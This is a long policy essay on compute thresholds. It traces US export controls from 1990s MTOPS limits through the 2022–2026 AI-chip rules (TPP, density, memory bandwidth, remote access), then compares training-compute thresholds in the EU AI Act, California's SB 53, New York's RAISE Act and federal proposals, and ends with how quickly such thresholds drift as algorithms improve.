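American export controls on computers have the longest record of any rules set in computing units. Since the early 1990s, exporters have needed a government licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. Because computers change much faster than power stations, these controls have gone through several measures in that time, whereas China used one energy measure for two decades before starting to replace it.

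Such a limit is formally a trigger for licensing, since a company can apply to sell a faster machine, but it works as a ceiling if officials refuse nearly every application.

### Millions of theoretical operations

In the 1990s, officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated this from the design of a computer's processors, not from tests of how fast the computer ran real programs. An Intel 386, a common processor in personal computers around 1990, scored about 6 MTOPS.

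For civilian buyers in China or Russia, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996, 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in January 2002. Congress's audit office, the GAO, calculated in *Export Controls* (2002) that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993.

An earlier report, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), describes how the White House arrived at a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processor then scored between 3,000 and 4,000, and the industry expected machines with eight newer processors, scoring 26,000, to be widely available by early 2001. The White House set the limit just above that because it thought nobody could control machines sold in such numbers. This reasoning is based on availability and does not consider what an adversary could do with the computers. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran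 on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and 47 of them ran on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. The president's report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications.

Officials could also misjudge the market. They raised the limit to 190,000 because they expected ten manufacturers to be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. In May 2002 GAO found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others said that such a powerful server had neither the software nor the demand it needed. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study to check it. Gosplan had the same problem when it relied on ministries to report their own needs.

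### Linking small machines together

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each far below the limit, into a cluster and have them work on one problem. By 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the White House set the following year. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective, and its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the controls covered.

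American officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department thought they had made the fastest computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful computer, and staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had said that clusters were easier to build than to run. A cluster does well if each machine can work on its own part of a problem for a long time, but if the machines must constantly exchange results, they spend much of their time waiting for the network. The limit therefore probably still hindered some military work after clusters appeared. GAO seems to have thought so, since it objected in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves.

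### The new measure of 2006

By then the measure also ranked computers badly. An operation on 16-bit numbers counted half as much as one on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations generally need. Cheap processors had begun to do several short operations at once, mainly to handle sound and pictures. A processor that did four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation could double its score without simulating an explosion any faster.

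The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, replaced the measure in April 2006. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had also treated ordinary processors too much like vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and suit some military work unusually well. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only 64-bit operations and gives the two kinds different weights:

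APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors and N the peak speed of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The limit was 0.75, so a vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary computer at 2.5 trillion. BIS based the weights roughly on how well the two kinds performed on real applications.

BIS chose the limit knowing that China had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. It stopped trying to control machines like those and kept controls on specialised ones that other countries could not easily copy. This was a sensible way to deal with drift, but the drift continued. In December 2009 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to raise the new limit as well, according to Visual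 Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In 2006, BIS dropped operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer from its count because it judged them a poor measure of military computing. But neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, so developers train them mostly with these operations. BIS had to count them again when it wrote controls on AI chips in October 2022.

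The new rule applied to exports to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the aim was to limit China's military modernisation and surveillance, including through advanced AI models. The main test for a chip had two conditions, and BIS controlled only chips that met both:

trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits ≥ 4,800

rate of data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

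The A100, a chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, and the A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule only just covered it. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800.

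The second condition was meant to limit clusters. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between the chips leave them idle until data arrives. With their slower links, the A800 and H800 were somewhat worse for training, but skilled engineers could make up much of the difference. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers reserved part of each chip to manage communication so that the chips could exchange data while they calculated.

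Nvidia acted lawfully. BIS had published a line with two conditions, and Nvidia gave up the feature that cost its customers least.

### Total processing performance and density

BIS closed this gap a year later. It dropped the condition on data transfer, as the National Law Review reports, so a chip could no longer escape through slower links. The October 2023 rule uses two formulas:

TPP = 2 × M × b

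density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. Each step counts as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The area includes only parts of the chip made with advanced transistors.

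TPP gives a 16-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 64-bit one. The 1990s measure gave it half the weight, the 2006 measure gave it none, and the European Commission's count of training compute weights the two equally. Each choice suits a different purpose, so a limit set in one unit has no simple equivalent in another.

Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) and Export Compliance Daily set out the thresholds for data-centre chips:

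| Category | A chip falls into it with |
|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful chips | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The density test is meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, as Baker McKenzie explains. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design, with a TPP of about 15,800, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be about 19, and BIS would still control all four. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600, and linking that many small chips would be slow and expensive.

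### Why the H20 was still a good chip

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400, and its density was 2.9, under the threshold of 3.2 that applies to chips with a lower TPP. These figures follow from Nvidia's specifications and approximate chip areas:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
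| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 calculates at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, so a training run limited by calculation speed would take more than six times as long on the same number of chips. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and its links to other chips are just as fast because BIS no longer used link speed to decide which chips to restrict.

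Memory speed matters a great deal when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token of an answer. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is nearly 20 per cent faster for a single user, though its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. A busy service processes tokens for many users each time it reads the parameters, which uses more arithmetic and shifts the advantage back towards the H100.

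In 2023, leaving memory out of a rule aimed at training was perhaps acceptable. The omission has since become more serious, because developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of practice answers, and the H20 is good at producing them.

### Country quotas and permitted sales

In January 2025 BIS came close to allocating compute among countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have given most countries outside a group of close allies a quota of 790 million TPP to last until the end of 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. Governments would have had a reason to exaggerate their needs. Even for some shipments to allies such as Japan, the buyer would have had to certify its commitments to BIS in advance if the total exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, according to JD Supra. The new administration announced in May 2025 that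 it would not enforce the rule, so it provides no evidence of how such quotas would work.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 chip, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Chinese authorities then discouraged their companies from buying the H20.

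In January 2026 BIS went further and dropped its presumption that it would refuse applications to sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For these chips, exceeding the ceiling once again triggers a review instead of a presumed refusal. The rule names two examples, the H200 and AMD's rival MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits around products it was willing to allow, much as the White House did in 2000.

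The memory speed test addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed. BIS also added conditions unrelated to speed. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. China's allowance therefore depends on how well a chip sells in America, which has little to do with how dangerous the chip is.

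An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must also test a sample from every shipment. This is a much better check than the Soviet one, in which a buyer that needed to meet its own plan confirmed the seller's figures.

### Smuggling and remote access

Unlike a company that designs a chip to fit under the performance limit, a smuggler leaves the chip unchanged and lies about where it is going. A better formula for the limit therefore does nothing to stop smuggling. Stopping it requires finding out where chips end up, which has long been a weakness of export controls. As early as 2002, GAO reported that the United States could not monitor how buyers used many of the computers it exported to places such as China.

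The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) was about 2.2 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China that year, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that smuggling may have supplied about as much processing power as lawful H20 sales did.

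Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries over the internet, so the chips never entered China. American officials had closed off one version of this by looking at ownership. Since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the company is located. This resembles adding up the energy use of a whole conglomerate instead of one listed firm. But the rule did not clearly cover a Singaporean data centre that owned the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer.

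One such company, Singapore-based Megaspeed, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China, so the case may also involve smuggling.

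BIS responded in November 2026 with a rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. An owner that later starts providing that much also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that operators must add up the TPP of data centres that they have linked to work as one, so BIS has dealt with at least some of the cluster problem. The law firm also describes some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable.

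The threshold equals about 760 H200s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, these could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. They would need about four years to match the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so a single rental below the threshold could not support a very large training run. A Chinese company could still try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training but would work well for running finished models, because each site can answer its own users. The threshold also does not include memory speed, although BIS had added a test for it only ten months earlier.

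The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption makes a rule otherwise based on quantity depend partly on how the chips are used, so BIS will have to rely on data centres to know what their customers are running. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements.

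### What the controls achieved

The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models, as DeepSeek showed with its H800s. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Liang had some incentive to complain about the controls, but DeepSeek would not have needed to work so hard to get around the slow links between its chips if it could easily have bought all the chips it wanted.

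The United States also had far more total computing power than China. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and Chinese owners may have been more secretive than American ones, so China's true share could have been higher.

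The controls' share of this gap is hard to estimate, because American cloud companies were outspending their Chinese rivals anyway and China itself later discouraged purchases of the H20. But Chinese companies were willing to buy weakened chips in large numbers, pay smugglers and rent data centres abroad, which suggests that they would have bought many more of the best chips if they could have. The controls probably widened the gap considerably, even though companies found a way round each version within a year or two. They also gave Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a home market with less foreign competition, which could narrow the gap later.

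The chip controls have held up better than the computer limits of the 1990s in one respect, because the restricted products are harder to replace. The machines restricted in the 1990s soon became ordinary office equipment, and clusters of cheap parts could replace many of them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and replacing them takes a great many weaker ones. Even so, BIS dropped its test of link speed in 2023, after Nvidia had escaped the controls by slowing the links between its chips. In 2026 it added a test of memory speed, which the H20 had shown to be missing from the 2023 formulas.

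## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Export controls restrict who can buy fast chips. Several newer laws instead impose extra duties on developers who use more than a threshold number of operations to train a single model. All of these laws let developers cross the threshold, but they differ in what developers must then do and in how easily officials can change it.

### The European Union's AI Act

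The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put them on the market. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

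A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish, especially before anyone has tested the model, so the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the upper tier.

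The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. The EU can therefore catch some of the models that the threshold misses, if somebody notices them.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the figure. The 2026 amendments to the Act mainly postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI and did not change the figure, and the Commission has apparently not yet used its power to do so.

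Providers above the threshold have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a company just for refusing to hand over information. Providers therefore have more reason to stay, or appear to stay, below 10²⁵.

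The Commission uses a lower figure to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The figure is only a guide, so a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech does not qualify, even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The rule spares the many businesses that make small adjustments to a model for their own use.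 But a small amount of extra training can strip out a model's safeguards, so the rule is a better test of how much of the training a company did than of how much more dangerous it made the model.

### The American order of 2023

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they were protecting it from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold was sensible because even a small model can contain dangerous information about viruses.

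The order required the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date, and the department could have done so without asking Congress. But thresholds set by executive order are also easy to abolish, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. State laws still use the figure of 10²⁶.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, a milder law with the same threshold, which took effect the following January.

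SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun training one. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and must meet additional requirements.

Some of the duties apply to the company. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Other duties apply to individual models. A frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, and large developers must include the results of their risk assessments.

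Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and five others with 5 × 10²⁵ each. The first model makes the company a large frontier developer, so it needs a framework. But it needs a release report only for that model, even if one of the smaller five is more capable.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes two differences: New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and its law has no whistleblower protections. It adds that both states put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have put some on compute providers and auditors. Nobody outside the developer therefore has to confirm its compute count. That may be tolerable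 for a reporting law, but Soviet plan reports became inaccurate when nobody independent checked them.

Neither state lets an official change the 10²⁶ threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. This is why Executive Order 14110 could cover planned training runs and why the EU can expect notice before a run ends.

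In June 2025 the expert group Newsom set up after the 2024 veto was slightly less favorable to compute as a first filter than Heim and Koessler are. It compared possible thresholds by how early officials could apply them, how easy they were to measure and whether outsiders could verify them. It preferred training compute to other measures of what a model costs to make, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

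Compute thresholds also exempt small developers, but a threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts many more of them than one of 10²⁵. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, and 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A university department is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident, but plenty of start-ups can raise $14 million. The price also falls as chips improve, so a threshold that exempts small firms today will exempt fewer of them in a few years, even if no firm grows.

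### What counts towards the total

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates include only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. That was reasonable when the later stages needed little computing, but it is less so now that developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many practice answers and learns from the ones that score well.

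California counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model). What is counted can matter a lot for a model close to a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the final pretraining run, 0.2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, 2.8 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data, and 2 × 10²⁵ for an earlier run that it abandoned.

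| What the rule counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run only | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, plus the abandoned run | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |

With a threshold of 10²⁶, the last two rules cover this model but the first two don't. California's wording clearly includes the compute in the second row. It is debatable whether the "original training run" includes writing the texts for that run, and a developer at 9 × 10²⁵ would have good reason to argue that it doesn't.

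The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to write training text that is later discarded, which can be the largest item in the total. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a model writes 100 texts and then trains on the best ten, the writing takes 200 units of compute and the training takes 60. A developer that left out the writing would report less than a quarter of the total.

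It is unclear whether failed training runs should count toward the total. California's definition does not mention them. The EU counts activities intended to improve the model's capabilities, so a developer could argue either that a failed run counts because it had that aim or that it doesn't because it contributed nothing to the finished model. Leaving out a run that contributed nothing seems fair, since the count is supposed to indicate what the model can do. But if the developer restarted from a copy saved halfway through the failed run, the first half went into the model and belongs in the total.

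Leaving out failed runs also makes the count harder to check. A cloud company can see how many chips its customer used and for how long, but usually not which runs succeeded. If it records 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer reports 9 × 10²⁵, the difference may be real experiments or training mislabelled as experiments. An auditor would need the developer's internal records to tell which.

The rules also differ in how they treat modified models. SB 1047 would have counted a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold was fixed, whereas the Commission's one-third threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. Under SB 53, a company that lightly adjusts another firm's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used enough compute.

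That last rule is fair to small firms but leaves a possible gap for large groups. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company adds 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither company has used that many. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but does not expressly add up their computing. A court might well disregard this split. But when energy quotas covered only some of their companies, Chinese conglomerates moved production to the others. Legislators could easily close the gap by adding a sentence to the law.

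### The dispute over a federal threshold

Congress has several proposals for a national law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft called the Great American AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁶, in line with California, New York and a similar bill in Illinois. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps that figure.

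The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do so. This restriction suits legislators who worry about burdening more and more firms as computing gets cheaper, but it is a poor fit for a bill about catastrophic risk, where missing a dangerous model is probably the worse mistake.

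When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised the law for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) recommended a lower threshold, covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria every year. A covered company's regular risk reports would include every model it offers to the public, even capable models trained with little compute.

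| Rule | Training compute | Money test for the main duties | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none | European Commission |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | none | Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million a year | state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million a year | state legislature |
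| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Commerce Department, upwards only |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | not settled; an agency would review it yearly |

The FRONTIER Act also has a higher tier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would need an assessment by a licensed outside body. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and has $10 million in revenue would meet Anthropic's money test but fail the other three, because they all require more revenue.

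On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the threshold, and that big laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

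Sacks is right that many start-ups can reach 10²⁵ FLOP and that fixed costs weigh more on small firms. His objection is strong against a bill that relies on compute alone but weak against one that keeps the money tests from Anthropic's framework, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget is not a small firm. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

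Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, which would gain from a higher threshold. Anthropic can easily afford compliance staff, and a lower threshold could burden competitors that can't. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the company's reply that the lower threshold may affect it more than most rivals, because it believes it trains models more efficiently and says most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a fair point about duties that attach to each model, but it is less convincing for duties that attach to the company. If Anthropic has even one model above 10²⁶, it owes those duties under either threshold, while a large rival whose biggest model took 5 × 10²⁵ would owe them only under the lower one.

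Safety advocates, who mostly want stricter rules, criticized other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that evaluators could take payment from the laboratory they were checking, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Under these rules, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would cover more models without ensuring that anyone examined them properly.

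The draft would also override the parts of state law on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, so a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

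## How well training compute tracks capability

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator who looked only at single training runs would miss some of the most capable models in the world.

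The same day, Anthropic's chief science officer argued more broadly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms account for so much recent progress that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it does nothing to slow its own research.

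McCandlish wrote "most", and the exceptions may well be the strongest models. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't check the claim. The disclosure also helps the company argue that Congress should adopt a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the statement is probably true as worded, because many employees know the real figures, and McCandlish admitted that publishing the statement would help competitors.

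### What outsiders had guessed

The disclosure surprised people who follow the subject closely. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, on some 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nesov now thinks Anthropic used about half as much hardware, running 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at half the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. Together these changes lower the estimate to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov added that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶.

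Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total computing supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes this guess, found no reliable estimates for recent models to compare it with. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but called the figure speculative and gave a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. McCandlish's statement covers only 2026, so it doesn't settle the figure for Opus 4. Anthropic had corrected outsiders before, saying in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (Willison, 2025).

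A regulator with only public information would have to guess in the same way. Chip purchases show roughly how much computing a company has, but not how it divides that computing among training runs. The laws therefore depend on developers to report when they cross the threshold. If a developer reports nothing, the regulator cannot tell whether the developer trained efficiently enough to stay under the threshold, miscounted or lied.

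### How quickly a threshold drifts

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will then take less after t years:

compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

If g is 3, the same capability takes 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years. The speed of the drift depends heavily on g:

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
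|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold comes from the US executive order of October 2023. Even if the compute needed for a given capability has fallen only threefold a year since then (g = 3), a capability that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 3 × 10²⁴ now. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would offset about two years of that decline.

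The best-known estimate of g is close to 3. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, though dozens of alternative statistical models gave a wide range of answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from the prices people pay to use models. It found that the price of a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these estimates alongside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

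Epoch AI's figure covers only pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements in the later stages added a further threefold gain each year. Multiplying the two gives a g of about 9. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, then estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same level. The median estimate was a tenfold fall each year, but the estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers called them unreliable.

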